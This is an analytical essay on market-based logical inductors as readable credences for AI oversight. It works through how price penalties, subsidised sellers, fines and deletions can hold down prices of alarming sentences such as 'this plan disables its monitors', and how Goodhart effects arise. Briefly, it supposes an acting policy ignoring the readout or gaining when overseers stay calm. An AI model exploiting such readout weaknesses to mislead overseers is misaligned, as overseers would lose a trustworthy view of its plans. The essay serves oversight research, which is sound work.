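# What happens to readable AI credences when overseers train or select on them

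## How a market of traders gives an AI system readable credences

A credence is a degree of belief in a sentence, written as a number from 0 to 1. In most machine-learning systems, a person can't simply look this number up. A neural network that plans an action may well compute something like an estimate of whether the plan will hurt anyone, but it isn't labelled, so researchers have to search for it with statistical tools. Some proposed AI designs avoid this search by storing the system's beliefs as prices in an internal market. Programs inside the system buy and sell shares in sentences, and the current price of a sentence serves as the system's credence in it. An overseer who wants the system's credence in "this plan disables its monitors" can look up the price of that sentence.

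A readout is any number that people take from inside a system and treat as a report of what the system believes or is doing. A good readout tempts people to interfere with it. If the price of a worrying sentence is high, developers can train the system until the price falls, or build several systems and keep the one whose prices look best. Either step may lower the price without changing whether the sentence is true. How easily that happens depends on how the market sets its prices.

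Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed the mathematics for such a market in *Logical Induction*, though they were asking a different question, namely what good credences look like for a reasoner with limited time to compute. Ordinary probability theory handles uncertainty about the world, such as the outcome of a coin toss, but not uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, then 1+1=2 implies that it is, and the laws of probability require at least as much confidence in the digit as in 1+1=2. A reasoner that obeyed those laws would have to know the digit before computing it.

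### Shares, prices and settled sentences

The market uses a formal language that can describe arithmetic and computer programs. Each sentence φ has a share that is worth 1 dollar if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n the market posts a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for every sentence, and anyone may buy or sell at that price. A price of 0.75 corresponds to a credence of 75%. Garrabrant and colleagues picture a person filling in an enormous spreadsheet, with one row for each sentence and one column for each day.

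A program called the deductive process determines which shares pay out. It publishes a growing list of sentences as true, starting with a finite list D₁ on the first day, then a list D₂ that contains D₁ on the second, and so on. In the standard example, Dₙ contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic (the usual axioms for the whole numbers) that has a proof of at most n characters. Once the list fixes a sentence as true or false, the sentence is called settled, and bets on it pay out. This kind of deduction is slow, and the market is meant to produce sensible prices long before the proofs arrive.

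Until then the value of a share is unsettled, so the accounting has to allow for several possibilities, which we can call plausible worlds. A plausible world on day n assigns true or false to every sentence, makes everything in Dₙ true, and respects the meanings of "and", "or" and "not". This test is deliberately weak, so a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is both a 7 and an 8 counts as plausible until the deductive process has published enough to exclude it.

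### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that outputs a strategy for each day. The strategy specifies how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, as a function of all prices up to and including that day's. It must be continuous, meaning that a tiny change in a price produces only a tiny change in the order. The construction would fail without this restriction. For example, a sentence might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. If a trader could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above, there would be no price at which the trader stopped trading. A continuous trader that buys at one price and sells at another must have some price in between at which it does neither.

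In an example from the paper, the market prices "1+1=2" at 90 cents, "1+1≠2" at 5 cents, and Goldbach's conjecture (every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes) at 98 cents. A trader that can do basic arithmetic and assigns Goldbach's conjecture a probability below 98% buys four shares of the first sentence, sells three of the second and sells one of the third. The trade costs 4 × 0.90 − 3 × 0.05 − 1 × 0.98 = 2.47 dollars.

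The paper gives only the trader's outlay of 2.47 dollars, but its profit and risk follow from the same trades. Once the deductive process settles that 1+1=2, the four shares are worth 4 dollars and the three sold shares cost the trader nothing. If Goldbach's conjecture is true, the trader owes 1 dollar on it and ends 53 cents ahead; if it is false, the trader ends 1.53 dollars ahead. To make that profit, the trader risked losing 2.47 + 3 + 1 = 6.47 dollars, which is its loss in the worst world that is plausible before settlement, where 1+1=2 fails and Goldbach's conjecture holds.

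A trader can make a profitable trade without exploiting the market. It exploits the market only if its net worth never falls below some fixed floor, in any plausible world on any day, and has no upper limit. Suppose the market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents forever, a trader buys one share a day, and the sentence is settled on day 10. By day 9 the trader has spent $4.50 on shares that are still worth nothing in some plausible world, and that is the most it can ever be down. From day 10 on, every share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so each new share adds 50 cents of profit. The trader is $50 ahead by day 100 and $500 ahead by day 1,000, and its profit keeps growing without limit.

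A trader can exploit the market even if the traded sentences are never proved or disproved. Suppose arithmetic proves "φ or ψ" but proves neither φ nor ψ. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for 5 dollars in all. When the deductive process publishes "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every remaining plausible world, so the shares are worth at least 10 dollars. If the market keeps offering those prices, the trader can repeat the purchase without limit. Many of the sentences overseers care about may never be clearly settled, but the market still constrains their prices through their logical ties to other sentences.

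A sequence of prices is a logical inductor if it meets the logical induction criterion, which requires that no efficiently computable trader can exploit the prices. A trader is efficiently computable if the time it needs to write its strategy for day n is at most polynomial in n. This criterion weakens the older "Dutch book" standard, which says a rational person's credences must never let a bookmaker assemble a set of bets that the person is certain to lose money on. Only a reasoner that knows every logical fact could meet that standard. The logical induction criterion allows losses, even certain ones, as long as no efficient strategy can accumulate them without limit.

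Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for any deductive process. Their algorithm lists all the efficient traders, gives each a budget, and combines them into a single supertrader that includes more of them each day. It then searches for prices at which the supertrader's orders cannot earn unlimited profit. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist because the supertrader's orders vary continuously with prices.

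### Observations, and the cost of running the algorithm

Everything so far concerns mathematics, but "this plan disables its monitors" is a claim about machines and people. The natural extension is to feed in observations as if they were theorems. We add new symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on to the language, where bₙ means "the nth bit of the sensor log is a 1". When that bit arrives, the deductive process publishes either bₙ or its negation, so observation settles sentences about the log.

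Two theorems in *Logical Induction* support this. The first shows that the prices the market approaches over infinite time for strings of such symbols never fall below a fixed fraction of the probability assigned by a universal semimeasure. A universal semimeasure is an idealised predictor that matches every computable predictor up to a constant factor. The second theorem shows that conditioning a logical inductor's prices on an efficiently computable sequence of further sentences gives another logical inductor for the theory enlarged by those sentences.

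These results don't directly cover a camera feed, because the theorems assume that a program could generate the published sentences, and nothing guarantees this for the physical world. Garrabrant and colleagues remark in a footnote that an inductor can be given access to a random source, one bit a day, but they don't develop the idea. Somebody also has to define "disables its monitors" in terms of the log, and the price will track that definition even if it differs from what the overseers meant. The empirical version is a reasonable extrapolation, but it has less support than the mathematical one.

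The larger obstacle is the amount of computation required. The algorithm has to simulate an ever longer list of traders, including ones with nothing useful to contribute, and find prices that all of them together can't exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Nobody appears to have run a logical inductor at a useful scale, or to have trained one against its own prices. Evidence about the effects of such training therefore has to come from the theorems, incentive models, and analogies with human markets and with neural networks that have other kinds of readout.

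### Access, accuracy and use

A market inside an AI system is attractive because it offers a guarantee that people can read the system's credences. This guarantee has three separate parts. Access means that people can get a price, which is the system's credence, for any sentence on request. Accuracy means that the price tracks the truth. Use means that the system acts on the credence given by the price.

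An overseer has access to the market's credences almost by definition, since the market assigns a price to every sentence every day. However, on any given day the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues built prices all but finitely many sentences at exactly 0. An overseer who asks about a sentence outside that finite set gets a 0 that looks like confident disbelief but reflects no trading. The overseer can check for this by also asking for the price of the negation, because a pair of zeros strongly suggests that the market has not yet reached the sentence. Access to a credence also doesn't reveal the reasons for it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) concede in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same work, that the mechanism by which their inductor updates its beliefs "is not very transparent".

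Most of the theorems in the 2016 paper are about accuracy. In the table, an "efficient sequence" is a list of sentences for which a program can write down the nth sentence in time polynomial in n, no matter how hard that sentence is to prove.

| Theorem | Which sentences | What the price does |
|---|---|---|
| Limit coherence, with non-dogmatism | Any single sentence | Tends to 1 if provable, to 0 if refutable, and otherwise to a value strictly between |
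| Provability induction | An efficient sequence of theorems | The price of the nth sentence on day n tends to 1 |
| Recurring calibration | An efficient sequence of sentences that are all provable or refutable | Among sentences priced near 80%, the share of true ones tends to about 80%, if it settles down at all |
| Unbiasedness from feedback | As above, where a fast program can work out each answer before the next prediction is due | The average gap between price and truth tends to 0 |
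| Learning pseudorandom frequencies | As above, where no efficient method can pick out the likelier members | The price of the nth sentence on day n tends to the overall frequency, such as 10% for "this remote digit of π is a 7" |

Provability induction is the most striking of these, because the nth sentence may not be proved until long after day n. Suppose the nth sentence's price on day n were below 90 cents for infinitely many n. A trader could buy one share at such a price, wait for the proof, make at least 10 cents, and start again. By repeating this forever, the trader would make unlimited profit on a stake of one dollar, which the criterion forbids.

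The same argument shows why the guarantee is weak at any particular moment. The trader may have to wait a billion days between rounds, which makes no difference to the criterion. For any tolerance, the prices in an efficient sequence eventually stay within it, but the theorem doesn't limit how long that takes, and a market whose prices are absurd on finitely many days can still be a logical inductor. None of the five theorems directly covers an overseer who asks about one plan at one time. The nearest is unbiasedness from feedback, which suggests that if the system proposes a long series of plans, and the truth about each becomes known before the next price is due, then prices for "plan n disables its monitors" should have no lasting bias. Even this extends a theorem about mathematics to observations.

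Once people act on a price, it can also be an accurate forecast without measuring how dangerous a plan is. Suppose overseers stop every plan whose price for "this plan will disable its monitors" reaches 0.8, and every plan they let through does disable its monitors. The sentence is then true exactly when its price is below 0.8. *Logical Induction* proves that the prices of such self-referring sentences converge to the threshold, here 0.8, provided that the theory can prove the equivalence. That price would be an accurate forecast of what happens under the overseers' rule, but a poor measure of the plans, all of which would disable their monitors if nobody intervened. Overseers would do better to ask about "this plan would disable its monitors if left to run", though that sentence is harder to settle.

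Garrabrant and colleagues' 2016 paper contains no proofs or claims about how an AI system would use the market's prices, and they state that their algorithm is "not a decision-making algorithm". Their introspection results show that the market learns to price sentences about its own current prices correctly, but these results cover only the market. An AI system that acts also needs an acting policy, the part that chooses actions, and this policy may have its own estimates. Suppose a plan gains 1 unit but also loses 10 if it disables the monitors. If c is the credence that it will disable them, going ahead is worth 1 − 10c, which is positive only when c is below 0.1. If the market's price is 0.4 and the acting policy, weighing gains and losses in this way, still goes ahead, then it is using some other number, and the overseer has read a real credence that played no part in the decision.

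### Pressure on prices, and Goodhart's law

Developers can train or select on the readout in several ways. The most direct is a price penalty, which adds a term to the training loss that rises with the price of an alarming sentence, meaning one whose high price would make overseers intervene. If L is the ordinary training loss and P(a) is the price of the alarming sentence a, the system trains on L + λP(a), where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Developers can also select on prices without changing the loss, for instance by building a hundred systems, reading P(a) in each, and deploying one of the ten with the lowest prices. A matching loss has a better aim, which is to make the system use the market's prices when it acts. It penalises the gap between the acting policy's credences and those prices, for instance with the term (q − P)² for a policy credence q. Training can shrink that gap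 by moving q towards P or, if it also changes the market, by moving P towards q.

The general worry is known as Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The common modern version is that a measure tends to lose its link to what it measured once somebody optimises it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) uses an earlier scheme by Scott Garrabrant, first author of the logical induction paper, to split the law into four mechanisms, each of which applies to a price.

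Regressional Goodhart arises because selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its errors. The ten systems with the lowest prices for an alarming sentence will include some that are safer than average and some whose markets priced the sentence too low. Suppose the true risk and the pricing error are independent and normally distributed with equal spread. A system whose price is 0.20 below the average then has an expected true risk only 0.10 below the average. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest variant to overcome, since Bayes' theorem supplies the correction, whereas Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both are right, because overseers who know the size of the error can adjust for it on average, but they still can't tell which of the ten systems have low prices because of error.

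Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a measure into a region where its old relationship to the target fails. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low once the wind exceeds the instrument's limit. Developers may have checked prices against outcomes in ordinary systems, where alarming sentences traded between 0.05 and 0.6. If heavy training then drives all those prices below 0.001, the earlier checks have little bearing on what the new prices mean. *Embedded Agency* describes this variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply as a system scales up.

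How much harm selection does depends heavily on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure equal to the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is very weak when the errors are normally distributed. When they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's distribution, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scores, so stronger selection makes the outcome worse. Prices are confined to the range from 0 to 1, so the power-law case does not literally apply to them. It could still matter for systems that work with the odds, where prices of 0.001 and 0.000001 are far apart.

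Causal Goodhart requires an intervention. In the simplest case, someone changes the measure directly, as when a teacher raises students' marks without teaching them anything. Overseers do the same thing if they use a price penalty that trains the market to post 0.02 for "this plan disables its monitors" while the planner keeps producing the same plans.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate it with a historically doubtful story, which they treat as such, about British officials in India who paid for dead cobras, which led people to farm them. In a market-based system, the second party could be the acting policy, if it gains when overseers stay calm, or traders whose profits depend on a low price.

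## What the theorems say when a price is pushed down

Suppose developers add a price penalty to the training of a market-based system, and the system's plans stay exactly as dangerous as before. To see how far the price falls, take a long run of plans of which a fraction q disable their monitors, with nothing to mark out the dangerous ones in advance. The developers train the prices with a quadratic score, which charges (1 − p)² when a sentence priced at p turns out true and p² when it turns out false. The average charge is

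q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Without a penalty, the expected Brier score is lowest when the price p equals the true frequency q. A penalty of λp changes the slope of the total to 2(p − q) + λ, which is zero at p = q − λ/2. With q = 0.30 and λ = 0.2, the best price is therefore 0.20. The honest price of 0.30 has an expected score of 0.21 and a penalty of 0.06, for a total of 0.27. A price of 0.20 has an expected score of 0.22 and a penalty of 0.04, for a total of 0.26. Training therefore settles on the false price, even though the honest price has the better expected score.

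The size of the distortion depends on the score. With a logarithmic score, the loss is −ln p if the sentence is true and −ln(1 − p) if it is false. The best price under the same penalty then solves p − q + λp(1 − p) = 0. The table compares the two scores for λ = 0.2.

| True frequency | Best price, quadratic score | Best price, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.04 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.08 |
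| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Under the quadratic score, the penalty lowers every price of at least 0.10 by 0.10 and every smaller price to 0. Overseers who knew λ, and knew that training had reached its optimum, could add the 0.10 back. They couldn't recover the original from a price of 0, because the danger might have been one in twenty or one in a million. Under the logarithmic score, an event that sometimes happens never gets a price of exactly 0, because the loss would be infinite when it happened.

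A logical inductor's prices come from traders' orders, so it has no training score that developers could add a penalty to. They could instead overwrite the published number or subsidise a trader that sells the alarming sentence whenever its price rises above a target. The subsidised seller is more informative because the other traders can respond to it.

### What it costs to hold a price down

Suppose the seller has $50 and offers shares at 20 cents in sentences that turn out true 30% of the time. Each share is worth 30 cents on average, so the seller loses an average of 10 cents per share to the buyer, and its $50 covers about 500 shares. If the outcomes are independent, the money usually runs out after 400 to 600 shares. The price then rises back towards 30 cents.

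This assumes that sentences settle quickly. A share sold at 20 cents can cost the seller 80 cents. Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm includes a routine, the Budgeter, that shrinks a trader's orders so that the trader can't lose more than its budget in any plausible world. A seller with $50 can therefore have at most 62 unsettled shares. If buyers want more than 62 before any settle, the seller has to stop and the price rises early.

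Slow settlement also limits buyers. To prove that prices match the frequency in pseudorandom sequences, Garrabrant and colleagues construct a buyer that never holds more than one unsettled share in total. It quickly checks which of its earlier purchases have settled and buys again only as they do. If each sentence takes a month to settle, this buyer makes 12 purchases a year and gains $1.20 on average. It would need about 42 years to use up the seller's $50 on its own.

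### Why a permanent penalty breaks the criterion

Suppose the subsidy never ends, and for every n, the sentence "plan n disables its monitors" has a price of 0.20 on day n. Suppose also that each sentence eventually settles, and that 30% of them are true in the long run. The recurring unbiasedness theorem implies that no logical inductor has such prices.

The theorem applies to any efficient sequence of sentences that are all provable or refutable. Each sentence gets a weight between 0 and 1, set by any efficient rule that depends continuously on the prices so far, and the weights must have an infinite sum. The weighted average of price minus truth (1 if true, 0 if false) must then return arbitrarily close to 0 infinitely often, and if it converges, it converges to 0. Under the endless subsidy, with equal weights, it instead converges to 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.10. The theorem requires the truth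 about each plan to arrive eventually, but not necessarily before the next price is due.

Recurring calibration leads to the same contradiction, because sentences priced at 0.20 would be true 30% of the time. But calibration is easier to fake than unbiasedness. Suppose one adjustment lowers the price of alarming sentences that are true 30% of the time to 0.20, and another raises the price of an equal number of harmless sentences that are true 10% of the time to 0.20. Taken together, these sentences are true 20% of the time, so they look perfectly calibrated. Recurring unbiasedness still exposes the lowered prices, because its weights can select the alarming sentences alone.

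This protection is weaker when outcomes come in long runs. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and more sentences, where the sentences in each block are either all true or all false. Each block is larger than all the earlier ones together, so the overall share of true sentences swings between roughly 10% and 90% forever. If each block is equally likely to be true or false, the fair price is 0.50, but a price held at 0.40 would match the running average infinitely often, so recurring unbiasedness with equal weights can't rule it out. Something similar could happen with plans if every plan from one software version shared the same flaw.

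Unbiasedness from feedback applies if a fast program can work out how one block turned out before the next begins. The theorem allows weights that pick one sentence from each block, and the average gap between price and truth on those sentences must converge to 0. The trader that enforces this buys one share per block at 40 cents and gains 10 cents on average. But by the millionth sentence it has traded in only seven blocks, so its expected profit is 70 cents.

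A finite subsidy is compatible with the criterion. On day n, the algorithm's market maker sets prices at which the supertrader, the weighted combination of all the efficient traders, can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in any world. Those gains total less than $1 over all time. If developers combine their seller with the supertrader and have the market maker set prices against both, the two together gain less than $1. So if the seller can lose at most $50, the supertrader can gain at most $51. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that if any efficient trader exploits a market, the supertrader does too. Because the supertrader's gains are capped here, no efficient trader exploits this market, and its prices still form a logical inductor. If the subsidy is endless, the supertrader's gains have no such cap.

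The essay *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* proves a converse. It starts from any prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit, and adds one trader that always takes the opposite side of everyone else's orders. Supply and demand then balance at exactly those prices. The other traders' gains are bounded, so the balancing trader's losses are too, and a large enough finite budget will never run out. A commenter points out that the original algorithm has no such balancing trader, only a supertrader facing a market maker. The result still shows that a trader with finite money could have produced any distortion the logical induction criterion permits.

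### What the criterion still permits

This protection has a large gap, because it allows false prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if two markets have the same prices on all but finitely many days, then either both are logical inductors or neither is. In their example, somebody sets every price to 0 on the 23rd day, and the market is still a logical inductor. The same would be true if somebody did this on each of the first million days, even if later prices reacted to the false ones, because finitely many days of trading can earn a trader only a finite sum.

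Any real system runs for finitely many days, so no price penalty that developers could apply would strictly violate the criterion. From the contradiction with unbiasedness, we can infer which way the market pushes under a prolonged penalty, but not whether the price an overseer reads today is reliable.

Overseers also have no general formula for how long to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues show that if a program could take any provable sentence and any tolerance, and return a day after which the sentence's price stays within that tolerance of 1, it could be used to decide whether an arbitrary sentence is provable. One would search for a proof while checking whether the price is ever outside a tolerance after the day returned for it. No program can decide provability for a theory able to describe computations. Overseers can't speed up the correction by directing the market to concentrate on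 one alarming sentence either, since Garrabrant and colleagues note that their algorithm has no obvious mechanism for steering its deliberations.

The protection is weaker still for sentences that never settle. Non-dogmatism only stops the price of an unrefuted sentence from tending to 0. The proof uses a trader with $1 that buys one share for at most 50 cents when the price drops below 1/2, another for at most 25 cents when it drops below 1/4, and so on. If the price tended to 0, the trader could buy unlimited shares with its dollar, and each would be worth $1 in some plausible world. But if the price stops falling at 0.001, the trader buys only nine shares. Its best plausible profit is then a little over $8 if it paid the maximum each time, which doesn't count as exploitation because it is bounded.

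A sharper result, which the paper calls Occam bounds, is that the limit price of an unrefuted sentence stays above C × 2⁻ᵏ. Here C is a fixed positive number and k is roughly the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the sentence. For a sentence that takes 100 bits to specify, 2⁻ᵏ is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so an overseer couldn't distinguish the floor from 0.

Two bounds in the construction imply that a seller needs little money to hold down the price of a sentence that never settles, although Garrabrant and colleagues don't draw this conclusion. All the traders inside the supertrader can together lose at most $2, and the supertrader and the seller can together gain less than $1, so the seller is never more than $3 ahead in any plausible world. If nothing ever settles the alarming sentence, there is always a plausible world in which it is false and the seller keeps everything that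 buyers paid. At 20 cents or more a share, the seller therefore can't have sold more than 15 shares, and it loses at most 80 cents on each. About $12 is enough to hold the price at 0.20 forever, as long as the seller's daily offers are large enough to absorb the buying.

By the same reasoning, holding the price at 0.001 would take about $3,000. The sum grows without limit as the target price approaches 0, which non-dogmatism requires. By contrast, when the sentences kept settling, $50 ran out after only about 500 shares.

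The same $12 would cover an endless series of alarming sentences, as long as it always remained plausible that all of them were false. Overseers could create this situation themselves. If they stop every plan that looks dangerous, nobody finds out whether "plan n would disable its monitors if left to run" was true, and buyers who were right never collect. Stopping the plans is still sensible, but correcting the prices then requires some other source of evidence, such as running a sample of the stopped plans in a sealed test environment.

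### Paraphrases and arbitrage

Overseers can ask about the same danger in different words, and this limits what developers can do to a single price. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a trader that buys the cheaper of a sentence φ and its double negation, "not not φ", and sells the more expensive one. The number of shares it trades of each equals the gap between their prices. If a penalty holds φ at 0.20 while "not not φ" trades at 0.30, the trader buys a tenth of a share of φ for 2 cents, sells the same amount of "not not φ" for 3 cents, and keeps 1 cent. Both sentences have the same truth value in every plausible world, so the trader takes no risk and doesn't need either sentence to settle.

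The effect depends on how the developers lowered the price. If they subsidised a seller with enough money, arbitrage also lowers "not not φ" to 0.20 and raises "not φ" to 0.80. If the seller runs out of money, competition brings all the prices back. If the developers instead overwrote the published price of φ, so that nobody could trade at it, φ would stay at 0.20 while "not not φ" stayed at 0.30. An overseer who compared those two prices would notice the overwriting, but the same comparison would miss the distortion caused by a well-funded seller, because every paraphrase would have the same distorted price.

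The general theorem behind this, affine coherence, covers any linear relation between sentences, such as "these two have the same truth value" or "exactly three of these seven are true". If the relation holds in every world consistent with the theory, its instances form an efficient sequence, and its coefficients stay bounded, then the prices of the nth instance on day n come to satisfy the relation as n grows. In the second example, the seven prices come to add up to 3 even if the market can't determine which three sentences are true.

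Affine coherence gives no rate of convergence, but for double negation we can derive one from the algorithm. A trader whose order on day n is 4ⁿ times the price gap gains 4ⁿ times the square of the gap. This trade can't lose, so the Budgeter leaves it at full size. If the trader is tenth on the algorithm's list, its weight is 2⁻¹⁰. In the market with the $50 seller, its weighted gains can't exceed $53, the sum of the seller's $50, the $2 that the other traders can lose and the $1 available from the market maker. So from day 10 onwards, the gap is at most 233/2ⁿ. That bound is 0.23 on day 10 and less than 0.01 by day 15.

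The weak point in this calculation is the trader's place on the list, because the algorithm does not use the kth trader until day k. If the list orders programs by length, a program of 100 bits appears around place 2¹⁰⁰, and no system will run for that many days. The theorems hold for any order, so designers who want quick arbitrage could put the programs that perform it at the front.

Prices take longer to match when two wordings need a proof to show they are equivalent. For example, it might take a long argument about how the system is wired to show that "this plan disables its monitors" is equivalent to "after this plan, no alert can reach an operator". Until the deductive process publishes that equivalence, the first sentence is false and the second true in some plausible world. A trader that buys the first at 20 cents and sells the second at 30 cents would lose 90 cents in that world,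 so with a budget of $1 it can hold only one such pair at a time. Affine coherence still closes the gap eventually over a long series of similar pairs, but the prices of a single pair about one plan can differ until the proof appears.

Quantifiers such as "some" and "every" cause a related problem. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, criticise logical induction for not using the structure of first-order logic, the part of logic that handles quantifiers. They object that, unlike probability theory, it gives no account of how the price of "x has property P" relates to the price of "something has property P".

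Part of this objection concerns timing. The market's plausible worlds only have to respect "and", "or" and "not", so a world in which monitor 7 is off but no monitor is off remains plausible until the deductive process publishes the connection. Garrabrant and colleagues' coherence theorem guarantees that prices respect the connection in the limit if the theory contains the axioms of first-order logic. Overseers with a known set of monitors can avoid the delay by writing "some monitor is off" as "monitor 1 is off, or monitor 2 is off", and so on through the list. If that longer sentence trades at 0.20 while "monitor 2 is off" trades at 0.25, a trader can buy the longer sentence and sell the shorter one at no risk.

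Arbitrage doesn't link the prices of sentences that usually go together but have no provable connection. Suppose most plans that disable the monitors also stop a status signal by noon. If a seller holds the price of "plan 812 disables its monitors" at 0.20, the price of "the status signal stops by noon" can stay at 0.30, because no riskless trade connects them. Traders can still use the correlation to bet on the cheaper sentence, but they risk losing money. An overseer who thought to ask about the status signal would get a useful warning, because nobody had penalised that price.

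### Knowledge in the traders' programs

A price is one number, and the programs that trade on it may contain a great deal of information that it doesn't convey. Garrabrant and colleagues present this as a strength of their design. In the usual way of combining experts, each expert makes predictions, whereas a trader only has to find a mistake in the combined prices. It can profit from a gap between the prices of φ and "not not φ" without representing what φ is about. In the paper's illustration, the deductive process gives the algorithm only statements such as "#92305 or #19666 is true". Each trader may track one simple pattern, and no single program has to contain all the information behind a price.

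If a trader could earn money by exploiting a pattern in an efficient sequence of sentences that settle, the criterion forces the prices to reflect that pattern eventually. Knowledge can stay hidden where those conditions fail. In the $12 example, a buyer's program may contain the correct estimate of 0.30 while the price stays at 0.20, because the buyer has already spent all it can risk on shares that never settle. An overseer who reads only the price misses the evidence for 0.30, which is in the buyer's code and the shares it still holds.

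A pattern can also affect only the prices of sentences that nobody would think to write. For example, a trader might have found that a certain combination of file names and timing precedes a monitor failure. The market will price a sentence describing that combination, but an overseer has to think of the sentence before they can look up its price.

Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* argues that this sort of opacity is hard to avoid even when people fully understand the learning algorithm. Wyeth thinks a fairly short algorithm for intelligence is possible, but that its contents will come to look like noise as it learns and modifies itself. His most familiar example is neural networks, where a fairly simple training procedure produces an extremely complicated network. He also cites Shane Legg's proof that a predictor able to learn all sequences up to some level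 of complexity must be about that complex itself, and he notes that a perfectly compressed object looks random because no pattern remains to compress. Wyeth describes the essay as "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification", and it doesn't discuss markets.

The two mathematical arguments apply to a logical inductor less directly than they might seem to. Its algorithm can be short despite Legg's result, because it only has to learn patterns that efficient programs can detect, and it runs for far longer than those programs do. Its state also doesn't become random in the technical sense. If the deductive process publishes only theorems, the algorithm and the day number determine every price and every trader's holdings, so the whole state has a short description. But an overseer can't work out the prices and holdings from that description without running the algorithm. If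 the market also receives a sensor log, its state can be as complicated as the log.

Wyeth's broader point still holds, because a person can understand how the market works without understanding the programs that have made money in it. A commenter on his essay illustrates this with the fact that tyres are usually black. Programmers must either write such facts into the source code, which would make it hopelessly complicated, or write a learning algorithm that discovers them. The learning algorithm may be simple and legible, but the commenter notes that this was also true of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. With a market, people can at least check directly whether the system has learned this fact, by asking for the price of "tyres are usually black". This helps much less with facts that nobody has put into words.

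Another commenter objects that a learner doesn't have to be a black box, because some programming formalisms allow weighted sums of programs, which preserve much of the structure. The supertrader is such a sum, so an overseer could list exactly how much each trader contributed to the day's orders for an alarming sentence. A neural network's weights don't readily provide such a breakdown. The commenter also warns that very simple systems can behave in complex and unpredictable ways, so a transparent structure doesn't guarantee transparent behaviour. A third commenter accepts that an elegant, well-understood design can block particular failures, but points out that safety means blocking all of them.

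Even with a complete breakdown of the orders, the overseer would have to read the traders' code. Wyeth cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that some problems have no fastest program, because for every program that solves them there is a much faster one. A commenter explains that the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers, including answers that no general method could have computed. The list of efficient traders likewise includes programs with every possible table of stored answers. Some of those tables will happen to be right about which plans disable their monitors, and the traders that use them will grow rich. An overseer who traced a high price back to one of these traders would find correct answers in its code but no reasoning to check.

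## When traders gain from keeping alarming sentences cheap

In a plain logical inductor, no trader gains from a low price in itself. The algorithm counts only a trader's cash and the value of its shares, so a trader can profit from a cheap sentence only by buying it, which pushes the price back up. Anyone who holds the price below the true risk loses money to these buyers, as the developers' subsidised seller did.

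Traders are programs with no aims of their own. The Budgeter lets a trader stake its winnings as well as its starting budget, so programs that make money place larger bets over time, and programs that lose money drop out. An economist's result that lying is profitable in some market therefore means, here, that programs with a dishonest rule gain influence over prices. The algorithm's list contains every efficient program, so it will include some programs with dishonest rules.

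Even an ordinary prediction market can reward a dishonest trade. Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* that someone who expects to trade again may post a false price, wait for others to follow it, and profit by correcting them. This distortion is temporary because the trader profits by correcting it. To gain from a lasting distortion, a trader needs another source of income, which overseers can create by attaching consequences to the price.

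### Fines and deletions

Developers who don't want an alarming sentence to have a high price could fine traders for buying shares in it, instead of adding a price penalty to a training loss. Suppose the price is 0.10, a trader's estimate is 0.30, and the fine is $5 for buying any number of shares. Buying x shares earns 0.20x − 5 dollars on average, which is positive only above 25 shares. Those 25 shares cost $2.50, so a trader with less money than that can't profit from its estimate, even if the estimate is accurate.

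This assumes that the price stays at 0.10 while the trader buys. If the price climbs steadily and reaches 0.30 after 50 shares, the average profit is 10 cents a share, and the total equals the fine. More generally, if it takes D shares to move the price by a full dollar, closing a gap of g earns Dg²/2. A fine of F then leaves every gap smaller than √(2F/D) uncorrected. In the example D is 250, so buyers ignore any underpricing of less than 0.20. Halving that threshold would require a market four times as deep. Sellers pay no fine, so they still correct prices that are too high, and the only remaining errors are prices that are too low.

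Developers could instead fine every trader $5 for each day the price is above 0.20, which would give traders a reason to sell. If the true risk is 0.30, selling at 20 cents loses 10 cents a share, so a trader that could hold the price down by selling fewer than 50 shares a day would lose less than the fine. But the sellers would still grow poorer, while traders that left the selling to others would avoid the fine at no cost. A daily bonus for low prices would do more damage, because it would give the sellers new money every day, and no logical inductor can absorb an endless subsidy.

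Deletion is harsher than any fine because a deleted trader also loses the profit on its shares, so no purchase is large enough to make up for the penalty. If developers delete every trader that holds an alarming sentence when the sentence's price passes 0.20, the price falls because the buyers are gone. Whatever their programs contained about monitors is lost too. This also distorts the prices of sentences that nobody penalised. For example, the same traders might have raised the price of "the status signal stops by noon", which would still have served as a warning if they had not been deleted.

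The deletion is never quite complete, because the algorithm's list contains infinitely many versions of every trading rule, for instance with a useless extra line of code. New copies of the informed buyers keep arriving, though later entries on the list have less weight. The surviving programs use their information about monitors to trade on every sentence except the alarming ones.

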